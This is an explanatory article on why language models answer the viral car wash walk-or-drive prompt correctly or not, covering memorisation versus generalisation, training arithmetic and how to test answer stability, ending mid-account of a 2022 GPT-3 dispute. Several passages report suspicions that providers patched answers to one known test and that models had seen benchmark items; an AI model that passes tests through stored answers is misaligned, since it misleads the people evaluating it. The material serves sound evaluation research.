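# Memorised or worked out? How to tell why a language model keeps giving the right answer to a well-known prompt

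## The question and the rival explanations

Some prompts become well known because large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer them wrongly. A Mastodon user named Kévin (@knowmadd) posted one in February 2026. He wrote, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away," and then asked, "Should I walk or drive?" *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that he tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four told him to walk. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

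People pasted the question into their own assistants and shared screenshots of the replies. A thread about it on the forum Hacker News drew 943 comments. Wunderlich, in *About the AI Roundtable*, points out that these one-off trials were unsystematic, and that an assistant's saved memories or the user's settings may have affected the reply. His own test, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, used the bare question and a forced choice between the two words. When each model was called once, 11 of the 53 chose "drive". Over ten calls each, only five chose it every time, and 33 never did. The polling firm Rapidata put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive", so either the question is harder than it looks or people answered too quickly.

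People became suspicious of the right answers almost at once. A forum post in *Culture War Roundup for the week of February 16, 2026* claimed that the big providers had started to get the question right "like somebody flipped a switch", but only in English and only with the exact phrase. A reply compared this to a programmer who finds that a function fails for one input and adds a line that returns the correct value for that input alone. Neither writer offered data. By early March, Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, had made a similar claim in IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*. She said the example would no longer work because it was on Reddit and had "been learned".

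That was wrong about models in general. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a later poll that used the exact wording, 28 of 44 answers were still "walk". In May 2026, Horrocks recorded 21 outright failures in 51 runs of a slightly reworded prompt (*The Carwash Test, Part II*). But some models now say "drive" every time, and Danilevsky could be right about those. Anthropic's Claude models passed cleanly in Horrocks's runs when the software set how long they reasoned. Horrocks writes that he cannot tell from outside whether that software works better than its competitors or whether the question was in the models' training data.

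### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) defines a language model as this mapping from a sequence *p* to a distribution P(· | *p*) over the next token. Software around the model draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete.

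Everything already in the text therefore affects what follows. Jo ran 20 trials in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to write down the task before answering. In all 17 correct replies, the task it wrote down was getting the car to the car wash, and in the 3 wrong ones it was getting the person there. Many assistants can write out long reasoning before they answer. Chris Hay, another scientist interviewed by IBM, said that the models that failed were typically small or had this "thinking" switched off.

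The draw is random, and a setting called temperature controls how random. When the only possible answers are "walk" and "drive", the log-odds, ln(P(walk) / P(drive)), measure how strongly the model favours "walk". Zero means the two answers are equally likely, and a negative value means "drive" is likelier. The software divides the log-odds by the temperature before the draw. With log-odds of 2.2, the answer is "walk" in about 90% of runs at temperature 1 and about 96% at temperature 0.7. At temperature 0 the software always takes the likelier token, which here is "walk".

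Real leanings can be much stronger than that. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured seven models on car wash prompts with a distance of 100 metres. Six favoured "walk", with average log-odds between 2.2 and 13.8 (odds of about a million to one).

A stable answer is one that a model gives in nearly every repeated run of the same prompt. At ordinary temperatures, this means the log-odds are large. At temperature 0, even a near tie looks stable. This is roughly why Jo ran his trials at 0.7, since at 0 the answers in each condition would have tended to be all correct or all incorrect. In either case, we can't tell from an answer's stability what made it likelier.

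That depends on training. The model's probabilities come from its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, a developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and has it predict each token from the ones before. An algorithm then moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more likely:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \nabla_\theta \log P(t \mid p; \theta)$$

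Here θ is the model's weights, *t* is the token that actually followed the text *p*, and η is a small step size. In practice, one update averages over many texts. An exposure to a text is one training update that includes it. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes "drive" more likely after the car wash prompt also shifts the probabilities after other prompts, sometimes usefully and sometimes not.

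Fine-tuning continues this procedure on a smaller set of chosen examples, often questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A user's conversation with an assistant does none of this by itself. Danilevsky explains that a correction leaves the model unchanged until the developer trains it again, and even then the correction is only one of many millions of pieces of data. A model's training cut-off is the date after which nothing entered its training data. Text that appeared later cannot have affected its weights, which is why the date of Kévin's post is useful.

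### Memorisation and generalisation

An answer comes from memorisation if it depends on the model having been trained on this prompt or a close copy of it. It comes from generalisation if the model learned something that also works on problems that weren't in its training data. The same answer can have either cause.

Even word-for-word reproduction of a training text leaves the cause open. Tiwari and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". The whole sentence may well be in the training data. But "John Doe" is such a common placeholder that the model might produce it without ever having met that sentence. In symbols, the probability of a continuation *s* after an opening *p* is

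$$P(s \mid p) = \frac{P(p \mid s)\,P(s)}{P(p)}$$

and it can be high merely because P(*s*) is high, that is, because the continuation is likely after all sorts of openings. Tiwari and colleagues therefore also checked how likely each continuation was after openings drawn at random from the training data. Between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would have labelled as memorised failed this stricter test. Their sequences were passages of text and "drive" is a single word, so the percentages don't carry over to the car wash. The worry does: "drive" might be a likely reply to any question about walking or driving.

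A cleaner test would compare models trained with and without the example. Researchers call the difference in performance counterfactual memorisation. Somebody still has to decide what counts as the example, so the test doesn't quite settle the question.

In principle, a developer could test for memorisation by deleting texts from the training data and training the model again. Deleting one copy of Kévin's post would probably change nothing, because reposts, news articles and the Hacker News thread all repeat the question. The model may well have memorised what these copies have in common, so the developer would also need to delete the near-duplicates, meaning texts that differ from the prompt only in wording or small details. If the retrained model then says "walk", it would be natural to say that the original model had memorised the answer.

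The developer could go further, though, and delete articles that explain the trick without quoting it, then similar puzzles about petrol stations and tyre shops, then every text about washing cars. A model that fails after this last deletion may simply not have learned what happens at a car wash, which it needs to know to work out the answer. Its failure is therefore not evidence against its ability to reason from what it knows.

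No step in this series is an obvious boundary. The steps differ in how much text they remove and how hard it is to state the rule for choosing it. A plain text search will find the copies, but finding every text that implies a thing must be present before anyone can service it requires something close to the understanding at issue. Drawing the line at near-duplicates is a convention, but it fits what people like Danilevsky seem to mean when they say a model has learned the example.

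### Four explanations of a stable right answer

Suppose a new release (a model version with its own name or date) says "drive" in every run. It may have a stored answer, meaning that training on the prompt or its near-duplicates tied that wording to "drive". The prompt could have appeared in web pages used for pretraining, or a developer could have added the embarrassing question to a fine-tuning set. Web pages that discuss the puzzle usually explain it too, so a model can learn the explanation along with the answer. So a reply that correctly says the car has to be there is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks.

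Alternatively, the release may have a general ability to take account of requirements that a question leaves unstated, which needn't involve any new facts. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, argue that models already have the necessary common sense but that a prominent number such as "50 meters" suppresses it. Some of Wunderlich's results are consistent with this. GPT-5 chose "drive" in seven runs out of ten, with the right reason, and wrote about fuel efficiency in the other three. A modest improvement in training could make such a model choose "drive" every time, even if it had never seen the prompt. The five models that were right in all ten runs are also evidence that a stored answer isn't the only possible explanation, because Wunderlich tested them in the same month as Kévin's post, which left very little time to train on it.

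One of those five was Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, while the larger and newer Gemini 2.5 Pro managed only four out of ten. Perhaps the small model really does keep track of the car. But it might also have a default answer, a reply that a model favours for a whole type of question whatever the details. Li and colleagues make this point about the car wash prompt: "drive" is what a model will say if it registers that the car must be there, and also if it has learned that driving is the safe reply to walk-or-drive questions. The two come apart when somebody wants to walk over and buy a gift card. The one model in their measurements that favoured "drive" for the car wash, GPT-OSS-120B, had only a weak preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. (The same model was right in just one of Wunderlich's ten runs, where it had to fill in a field for its reasoning,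 so its default, if that's what it was, did not survive a change of format.)

The remaining possibility is that the answer comes from something outside the model. An assistant combines a model with a system prompt (instructions the operator places before the user's message) and often with web search and other tools. Jo raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0 out of 20 to 20 out of 20 by changing only the system prompt. The successful prompt prescribed a sequence of reasoning steps and supplied facts about the user and the car.

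Web search can supply the answer more directly. In one poll by Opper, the company whose gateway Wunderlich used, Perplexity's Sonar Pro recommended taking the car, cited a source and mentioned the "AI car wash test" by name. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *"Car Wash" test with 53 models* got a similar result from Google's search assistant, which described the puzzle and explained why most models fail it. If the providers' answers did change overnight in February, as the forum post claimed, search results or an edited system prompt would explain the speed more easily than a newly trained model.

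It is hard to test a model without these surroundings. Horrocks found that GPT-5.2 with thinking off answered "walk" in ChatGPT but "drive" in Microsoft Copilot, which runs other companies' models inside its own product. Copilot's document retrieval had contaminated his earlier runs, so this time he had told it not to search and to use only its own reasoning. That instruction may have produced the better answer.

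The explanations predict different results when a tester changes something. In the table, the changed problem is the errand for a gift card, where "walk" is the right answer, and the earlier release has a training cut-off before February 2026.

| Explanation | Reworded prompt | Changed problem | Earlier release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | "Drive" near the familiar wording, less often further away | Often still "drive" | Usually "walk" |
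| General ability | "Drive" | "Walk" | "Drive" if it already had the ability |
| Default answer | "Drive" | Still "drive" | "Drive" if it had the same default |
| Something around the model | "Drive" while the search or instructions still help | Depends on what they supply | "Drive" too, in the same surroundings |

These are tendencies, and the entries for a stored answer are the least firm. A model trained on a hundred differently worded copies of a prompt may answer correctly under nearly any rewording. Comparing a model with an earlier release also needs care, because the two differ in far more than their exposure to one prompt. Horrocks recorded DeepSeek R1 getting his version wrong in April and right in May, after an update, and says he doesn't know whether the developer fixed it on purpose. Either a stored answer or a more capable model would explain the change.

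More than one explanation can hold for the same model. A developer might fine-tune on the car wash prompt together with fifty variants that need the same reasoning. The model could then have a stored answer to the original and still handle a new variant by generalising.

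## How one training example could fix an answer

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the car wash prompt alone, with "drive" as the answer, and the model sees the example only once. Whether "drive" becomes a stable answer depends on how much a single update changes the model and how much change is needed.

### How far the answer has to move

From here on, the log-odds are written with "drive" on top, as ℓ = ln(P(drive) / P(walk)), so a positive value means "drive" is more likely. A model that answers "drive" in 40% of runs has ℓ = ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41. Answering "drive" in 95% of runs requires ℓ = ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, so training has to add about 3.35 to ℓ.

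At temperature 0, a much smaller update is enough, because the model always answers "drive" once that answer's lead is above zero. An update that raised the probability of "drive" from 40% to 51% would add about 0.45 to the lead. A tester who ran the prompt 100 times before and after the update would see the score go from 0 to 100, although the model had hardly changed.

| Chance of "drive" before training | Log-odds | Shift needed to draw level | Shift needed to reach 95% |
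|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | already ahead | 2.10 |
| 40% | −0.41 | 0.41 | 3.35 |
| 10% | −2.20 | 2.20 | 5.14 |
| one in a million | −13.8 | 13.8 | 16.8 |

The top row roughly matches GPT-5 in Wunderlich's runs, and the bottom two rows show the weakest and strongest average preferences for "walk" that Li and colleagues measured. The same training example could determine the answer one of these models gives and make no visible difference to another's.

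### How hard one update pushes

Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a score for every possible next token. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, write out how training moves these scores. An update raises the score of the token that actually came next in proportion to the probability the model failed to give it, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to the probability the model wrongly gave it. For a choice between two words, one small step of the update rule from the previous section then shifts the log-odds by

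$$\Delta \ell \approx \eta \,(1 - p)\, \lVert \nabla_\theta \ell \rVert^2$$

where *p* is the chance of "drive" before the update and the last factor measures how sensitive the log-odds are to the weights. The push is strongest when the model is wrong and dies away as it becomes right. If nothing but *p* changed between exposures, going from 40% to 95% would take about 29 times as many exposures as going from 40% to an even split. Real optimisers rescale each step, so the exact ratio means little, but overtaking "walk" is much cheaper than burying it.

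The update also changes the log-odds ℓ′ for any other walk-or-drive prompt:

$$\Delta \ell' \approx \eta \,(1 - p)\, \nabla_\theta \ell' \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell$$

The product at the end is large when the two prompts' answers depend on the weights in similar ways. If it is large only for near-duplicates of the car wash prompt, the model has stored an answer. If it is also large for a question about taking a car to a tyre shop, the model has picked up something more general. If it is large for the errand to buy a gift card as well, the model has acquired a default answer. The training example is the same in each case, but the way the model was already organised differs. One example can therefore change the answer of a model that was already close to getting it right, without teaching it anything about what has to be at a car wash.

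### Early experiments on single exposures

In 2023, a couple of results suggested that large language models can learn an example without the many passes that engineers had long assumed neural networks need.

In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, Orhan (2023) trained 19 pretrained models, with between 125 million and 13 billion weights, on 600 sentences from blog posts too recent to have been in their original training data. Each model saw each sentence one, two or three times. In the recognition test, a model passed if it gave the studied sentence a higher probability than an unfamiliar one. After one exposure, almost all the models scored very highly, even when the two sentences differed by a single synonym, such as "obligation" and "duty". The recall test, in which the model had to complete a studied sentence from its first half, was harder.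 After one exposure no model came close to perfect recall, after two the best ones did well, and after three most were nearly perfect.

Recognition is closer to the car wash case, since the trained option only has to beat a rival. Orhan trained models on strings of random words from *Moby-Dick*. The models had at first favoured ordinary English sentences over these strings, but a single exposure reversed that preference. However, that exposure was one pass over the whole set of strings, so the models could have learned that gibberish in general had become common. Orhan also searched for the learning rates and batch sizes that gave the best memory, in about 20,000 runs overall, so his results are something of a best case.

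Howard and Whitaker (2023), in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, found the effect by accident while fine-tuning a model on multiple-choice science questions in three passes. The training loss, which is higher when the model gives the right answers less probability, fell suddenly from 0.8 to 0.5 at the start of the second pass and to under 0.2 at the start of the third. They first looked for a bug. Then they varied the learning rate during training and kept the questions in the same order. On the second pass, the loss plunged for questions the model had been trained on while the learning rate was high, and rose again for those it had been trained on while the rate was low. That pattern is hard to explain unless the model had memorised individual questions.

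If the loss is the usual cross-entropy, a loss of 0.8 corresponds to a typical probability of 45% for the right answer, and a loss of 0.5 to 61%. One exposure would then have raised the log-odds of the right answer by roughly 0.6. That increase would take a model from 40% to above 50%, but nowhere near 95%. The 0.6 comes from averages over many questions, so it is only a rough guide.

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, were more sceptical. They studied the Pythia models, whose training data is public, and looked for long passages that a model could reproduce word for word. In the largest model they tested, 94% of these passages occurred at least once in every five million training examples. They checked the remaining 6% by hand and concluded that the model probably hadn't memorised them from a single exposure. About half were templates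 whose variable parts were already in the prompt. Others were predictable sequences, such as numbered lists, or slight variants of texts that occurred more often than an exact-match search could show.

Stanford AI Lab's account of the work describes a prompt that contained the abbreviations for some liver enzymes. The model wrote out their full names exactly as in a text that occurred once in its training data. But a version of the model saved before it was trained on that text produced the same words.

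Huang and colleagues also tested single exposures directly. They put a new passage into one batch (the group of texts that share an update) and continued training for 200 steps. With 128 texts in the batch, the largest model could reproduce about 12 tokens of the passage at best, and about five when the words were shuffled. Larger batches weakened the effect, and Pythia's real training used 1,024 texts per batch. The experiment also favoured memorisation because it began with a freshly reset optimiser, which gives the first few batches more influence than usual.

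### A long passage and a single word

The sceptical result is about reciting passages, which is much harder than giving a one-word answer. To have an even chance of reproducing 50 tokens by sampling, a model has to give each correct token a probability of about 98.6%. Even at temperature 0, the correct token has to be the most probable in the whole vocabulary 50 times in a row, whereas "drive" has to be more probable than "walk" only once. A model could therefore be unable to recite Kévin's post and still give the right answer because it was trained on that post.

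The short answer is harder to fix when a model writes out its reasoning first, because the text before "drive" then includes that reasoning as well as the prompt. Training that changes the probability of the word straight after the question may have little effect on a word three paragraphs later. To fix the answer, training would have to change how the reasoning starts or what it concludes.

### Newer measurements

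Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) give a much cleaner estimate of what one exposure does in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They used OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developer had published the exact order of its training data. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of its main training, replacing about 0.2% of the data with documents of their own. These came from 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document of each pair to include. For comparison, they used the developer's original model, which had not been trained on any of these documents.

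For documents new to both models, one exposure raised the log-probability of each token by an average of 0.0221 by the end of the run, making each token about 2% more likely. For scientific papers, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures, up to 32, the highest number tested.

Suppose "drive", in the model that starts at 40%, gained this average amount from its first exposure. By the simplified rule above, the model would need about 12 exposures to draw level and about 350 to reach 95%. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, because most tokens in a long document are easy to predict and have little room to improve, while the pivotal word of a puzzle is harder to predict and has more room. Larger models also memorise more readily, as Huang and colleagues found. Still, *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports numbers in the same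 range for small models that learned invented facts during pretraining. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose steeply over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

In the OLMo experiment, training on other scientific papers also made papers left out of the training data more likely, by 0.0421 per token. Training on a paper itself added only about 0.0232. So even in an experiment designed to detect memory of individual documents, the model gained more on these papers from related text than from the paper itself.

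Sometimes what spreads is plainly wrong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, wrote 1,320 odd little texts and trained models on them one at a time. One text ended by associating joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also suggested vermilion for polluted water, sand and human skin. They scored this by how much the keyword's probability rose after unrelated openings on the same theme:

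$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{unrelated opening})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{unrelated opening})}\right]$$

Before training, the probability the model gave the keyword in its original context predicted whether the word would spread. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand leaked into other contexts after training, while those above it mostly did not. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models.

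In the main experiments, though, the model saw the one text 20 to 40 times, once in each consecutive batch of eight. When Sun and colleagues spaced the exposures 20 batches apart, the pattern was already clear after three.

A probability of one in a thousand corresponds to log-odds of about −6.9, and the models that Li and colleagues measured fall on both sides of that threshold. If the threshold carries over to walk-or-drive questions, which nobody has checked, a model with a mild preference for "walk" could learn "drive" for the car wash without its other answers changing much. A model with an extreme preference would be more likely to learn "drive" as a new default and start recommending the car for other short trips.

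Zhang and Emami looked at texts that occurred exactly once in ordinary training data. They trained models that differed only in the weight given to an extra loss term, which rewards high confidence in the training text. As this weight increased, the average loss on the endings of these texts fell from 3.42 to 2.94. So stronger pressure to memorise can improve a model's predictions even for a text it has seen only once. But they don't report the same loss for comparable texts the models had never seen, so part of the drop may come from a general increase in confidence.

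### Copies and repeats

Kévin's question was soon copied, and each copy that enters the training data exposes the model to it again. Copies are easy to undercount because, as Huang and colleagues found, a search for the exact text misses those with different spacing or a changed word.

More copies of the prompt don't necessarily make a model more likely to answer "drive". Many of the posts that made the prompt famous follow it with a chatbot's advice to walk, and a model trained only on those posts could become more likely to say "walk". Articles that explain the mistake push towards "drive". The net effect on a model's answer is hard to guess.

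A fine-tuning example doesn't have this problem, since the developer chooses the answer. Fine-tuning also makes each exposure count for more because its batches are typically smaller. One example contributes an eighth of the update in a batch of eight, but less than a thousandth in a batch of 1,024. And developers often go through a fine-tuning set several times, as Howard and Whitaker did.

The effect of repeating an example depends on whether the repeats are identical. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder. They trained some models on the same statement repeated in two formats, and others on 24 varied examples. Models trained on the repeated statement often just stated the fact when a question required them to apply it. Their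 answers contained the fact 26 to 28 percentage points more often than they were correct, compared with 3 to 4 points for models trained on varied examples. Repeating the same statement more times did not consistently improve the models' answers to these questions. A hundred identical copies of the car wash prompt are therefore likely to produce a narrower result than a hundred retellings.

### How fast a single exposure fades

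Each later update can undo some of the effect of training on an example. Orhan showed a six-billion-weight model his sentences three times, then continued training it on news articles. Recall fell sharply within about ten updates, then declined slowly and was still above chance after 100,000. Recognition declined much less. For random strings of characters, recall fell to chance almost immediately.

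In the OLMo experiment, documents from the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the run. But a document's position in training made little difference to its final effect, probably because the learning rate was higher early on and early documents started from a higher peak. Banaei and colleagues then put both models through the developer's full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 89% of the average remaining effect survived. This doesn't show whether an answer will survive from one release to the next, because a new release may come from a new training run.

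A model can stop giving a learned answer even though most of the training's effect remains. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model twenty facts in sequence. When they taught each fact with a repeated statement, the model could answer only 1% of questions about the earlier facts by the end, compared with 46% when they used varied examples. Yet among the facts taught with repeated statements for which the model now failed every question, a median of 69% of the original rise in log-probability remained.

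Suppose training adds 0.50 to the log-odds of "drive" over "walk" in the model that starts at −0.41, which puts "drive" ahead by 0.09. If only 69% of that increase survives, the log-odds end up at −0.06, and the model answers "walk" every time at temperature 0. A small further increase would bring "drive" back. So a model's answer can flip between two versions even if the model has learned or forgotten very little.

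Models seem to retain an example better when they see it at more than one stage of training. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model with seven billion weights forgot fine-tuning examples that were already familiar from pretraining about a quarter as much, under later fine-tuning, as unfamiliar ones it had learned equally well. A prompt that was common on the web before a developer added it to a fine-tuning set would be in the familiar group. Frequency isn't the only factor, though. The models in *LMEnt* (2025) forgot some facts that occurred more than a thousand times in their training data and learned others that occurred ten times or fewer.

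### One example that improves many answers

Training on a single example can also improve a model's answers to other problems, and the clearest case comes from reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on one problem. A program gave each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't. When the problem was a geometry question about a circle, the model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on 1,209 problems produced.

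Again, the model saw the one example many times. Each batch contained 128 copies of the problem, and the model attempted each copy eight times, for a total of 1,024 attempts per step over up to 2,000 steps. The model was getting the training problem right almost every time before step 100, but its scores on other problems kept rising long after that. With another example, about wind pressure on a sail, the model's reasoning on the training problem eventually turned into multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in, but its answers to the test problems stayed readable and accurate.

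The model can't have learned much mathematics from the sail problem. It could already do everything up to the last step, a cube root, and the official answer of 12.8 wasn't accurate (12.7 is closer). Much of what it learned was how to finish a solution. Before training, it often repeated itself at the end or failed to put its answer where the grading program could read it. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any readable answer, right or wrong, its MATH500 score still rose to 65.4%, compared with 72.8% when they rewarded correct answers to the same problem. The score still reached 64.4% when they replaced the official answer with 929725, which the model almost never produced. A term in their training setup that encourages varied output was enough to produce most of that gain.

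Format doesn't explain the remaining seven or so points. These seem to depend on working through a problem with several steps, because training on an example that asked only for the cube root did no better on MATH500 than the format reward.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested how far the effect extends. Training on one example raised Qwen2.5-7B from 40.8% to 65.2% on MATH500 but made Llama-3.1-8B slightly worse. On a collection of logic puzzles that both models found very hard, one example helped neither model, while full training raised Qwen from 1.5% to 42.6%. Training on a single logic puzzle that the model sometimes solved improved its results on other puzzles of the same type, but not on different types. The model could not learn from a puzzle it never solved, because there were no successful attempts to reinforce. The researchers conclude that one example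 mainly brings out abilities the model already has.

Training on one example can improve Qwen's score even on problems it has not seen before. Qwen had probably seen the MATH500 test, because when given the first 80% of a problem, it completed the text exactly in 40% of cases. Training may merely have helped it retrieve stored answers to those problems. But Qwen also improved from 27.2% to 69.2% on a set of puzzles about made-up mathematical operations, where the same completion test found no exact matches.

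Later work mostly agrees. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) examined the internal workings of a small model, with one billion weights, at 13 points during reinforcement learning on a full set of school mathematics problems. The model's internal signals of a reasoning mistake became no clearer, and the change they did find was concentrated at the final answer. Both results fit the idea that this kind of training makes a model use its best existing reasoning more often, though the second comes from only one model.

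None of these experiments trained a model on a question like the car wash one, but the same conditions for success can be applied to it. A model like GPT-5, which already chose "drive" in most of Wunderlich's runs, would produce plenty of correct attempts to reinforce. Training on this one prompt could make it check more often what an errand requires, including in similar questions about a tyre shop. A model that says "drive" once in a million attempts would almost never get a reward to learn from, so the developer would have to supply the answer by fine-tuning.

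In the successful case, both labels from the previous section would apply to "drive". It would count as memorised because the model would not have become reliable without this prompt in its training, and as generalisation because what the model learned also works on problems that were not in its training. So proof that a developer had trained on the car wash question would not show whether the model can handle a new question of the same kind.

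## First establish that the answer is stable

Before asking why a model gives the answer "drive", a tester should check that it does so consistently. If the model is right only half the time, people can find screenshots to support either the claim that it gets the prompt right or the claim that it gets it wrong.

### Running the test

1. Start a new session for every run, with saved memories and personal settings off. In a continuing chat, the model's previous answer is part of the text it continues, so the second answer isn't independent of the first.
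2. Send exactly the same text each time and keep a copy of it, including any system prompt.
3. Record the date and the full name of the model version. Jo gave "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929", where "Claude" would have covered dozens of different models.
4. Fix the temperature and the maximum length of the reply.
5. Turn off web search and other tools.
6. Note whether the model reasons before it answers and, if the software lets you choose, for how long.
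7. Decide on the number of runs and the scoring rule before reading any replies, then save every reply in full.

These settings can interact. Jo's *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) points out that setting a temperature for Claude Sonnet 4.6 through Anthropic's API (the interface other software uses to call the model) switches off its extended thinking. A tester who fixes the temperature for rigour may therefore be testing a different mode from the one people use in the chat app.

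Even using a dated version name does not fully guarantee that conditions run on different days are comparable. Jo ran one of the six conditions in the first car wash study about six days after the others, and could not rule out a change in Anthropic's service in between. Alternating between conditions on the same day avoids this problem.

Replies are hard to score automatically. Jo's first scoring program searched only for the words "walk" and "drive". Nearly every reply discussed both, so the program marked them as ambiguous and reported a pass rate of 0% in every condition. Its replacement searched for 14 ways of recommending the car and 9 ways of recommending a walk. It also had to strip out the asterisks that Claude puts around bold words, because "should **walk**" didn't match "should walk". Forcing the model to choose one word avoids these problems, but it changes the prompt and may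 change the answer.

### What a run of identical answers proves

Suppose a model has a fixed chance *p* of saying "drive" in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it says "drive" in all *n* runs is *p*ⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound on *p* is the value at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs, all with the same answer | Lower bound on the true rate |
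|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 299 | 99% |

A model that gives the same answer twice might still give a different one three-quarters of the time. Ten matching answers are much stronger evidence, but the five models that were right in all ten of Wunderlich's runs could still be wrong in about a quarter of future runs. Testing 53 models also made it more likely that some would get perfect scores by luck. A model with a true success rate of 70%, which is what GPT-5 scored, would get all ten right about 3% of the time. Anyone who tests dozens of models and picks out the perfect scores should run those models again.

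The same arithmetic works for wrong answers. A model that never outputs "drive" in 20 runs probably outputs it less than 14% of the time.

Small samples are even less useful for comparing two models. In Jo's tests with the same system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 17 of 20 runs and Sonnet 4.6 passed 20 of 20. If the two were equally reliable, all three failures would come from the older model about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. Jo then ran Sonnet 4.6 another 100 times, and it passed every time. Comparing Sonnet 4.5's 20 runs with those 100 lowers the 12% to about 0.4%.

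The formula fails if the runs aren't independent, as at temperature 0 or when an app stores replies and serves them again. Jo found a similar problem in InterviewMate, an interview coaching app. Its code for matching questions to prepared answers had a bug that affected questions of the same length, so it treated "should i walk or drive" as almost identical to "tell me about yourself", which also has 22 characters. The app then returned a prepared answer without calling the model, and it could have done so on every run.

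If the provider reveals the model's probabilities, a tester can read them directly instead of sampling. Li and colleagues added the fixed text "Final:" after each prompt and read off the probabilities of the two possible answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the one model that favoured "drive" at the car wash, the log-odds averaged 2.4 over six phrasings, which corresponds to a probability of about 92%. At that rate, 20 runs would all give "drive" only about 18% of the time. The probabilities also show how close a model is to changing its answer, which a perfect score over repeated runs does not. But this method only measures the answer the model would give without writing out any reasoning first.

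### The text around the question

A stable result can still depend on text that the user never sees. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 the car wash question 20 times under each of three system prompts, at temperature 0.7. All three included the same instruction to work through the situation, the task, the action and the result. One was a ten-line prompt consisting mainly of this instruction. The other two placed it within InterviewMate's real system prompt, which runs to more than 60 lines and has the model play a job candidate. These two differed only in the candidate's background.

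| System prompt | "Drive" in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Ten lines, mostly the reasoning steps | 20 |
| InterviewMate, first candidate | 0 |
| InterviewMate, second candidate | 6 |

Someone who tested only the first row would report a stable answer, and so would someone who tested only the second, but their answers would contradict each other. The difference between the second and third rows is more surprising, because a candidate's work history has nothing to do with washing a car. With 20 runs per row, a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

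Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to give its conclusion before reasoning. In a separate trial in the app, a reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", went through the steps, stated that the car had to be there and ended by telling the user to drive. That fits Jo's explanation, but Jo didn't test the long prompt without those instructions. The long prompt also differs from the short one in length, role-play and its limit of 30 to 60 words for most answers.

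The result of a stability test holds only for the model, system prompt and settings that were tested. Jo began the follow-up because InterviewMate's answer had changed from "drive" to "walk". Its developers had been adding instructions to the system prompt for months.

### The GPT-3 dispute of March 2022

Four years before the car wash prompt, people had a very similar argument about GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The economist Gary Smith had asked it some odd questions in January 2022 and published the replies. When he asked four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed, he got two yeses, one no and a question about whether he had a TV.

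In March, Smith read that OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors to label data for fine-tuning InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. He suspected that they were correcting GPT-3's answers by hand, so he tried his old questions again. He writes in Mind Matters' *The AI Illusion* that he asked about the stairs twice on 18 March and got the same sensible warning both times. He then made up some new questions, told one of his sons that the labellers would probably fix the answers soon, and came back the next day.

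| Question | 18 March | 19 March |
|---|---|---|
| Start a campfire with a match or a bat? | No definitive answer | A match |
| Should a quarterback lie down before throwing? | No easy answer | No |
| Does sour milk improve grape juice? | Not sure | No |
| Use random numbers to predict elections? | No definitive answer | No |
| Use random numbers to grade students? | No definitive answer | No |

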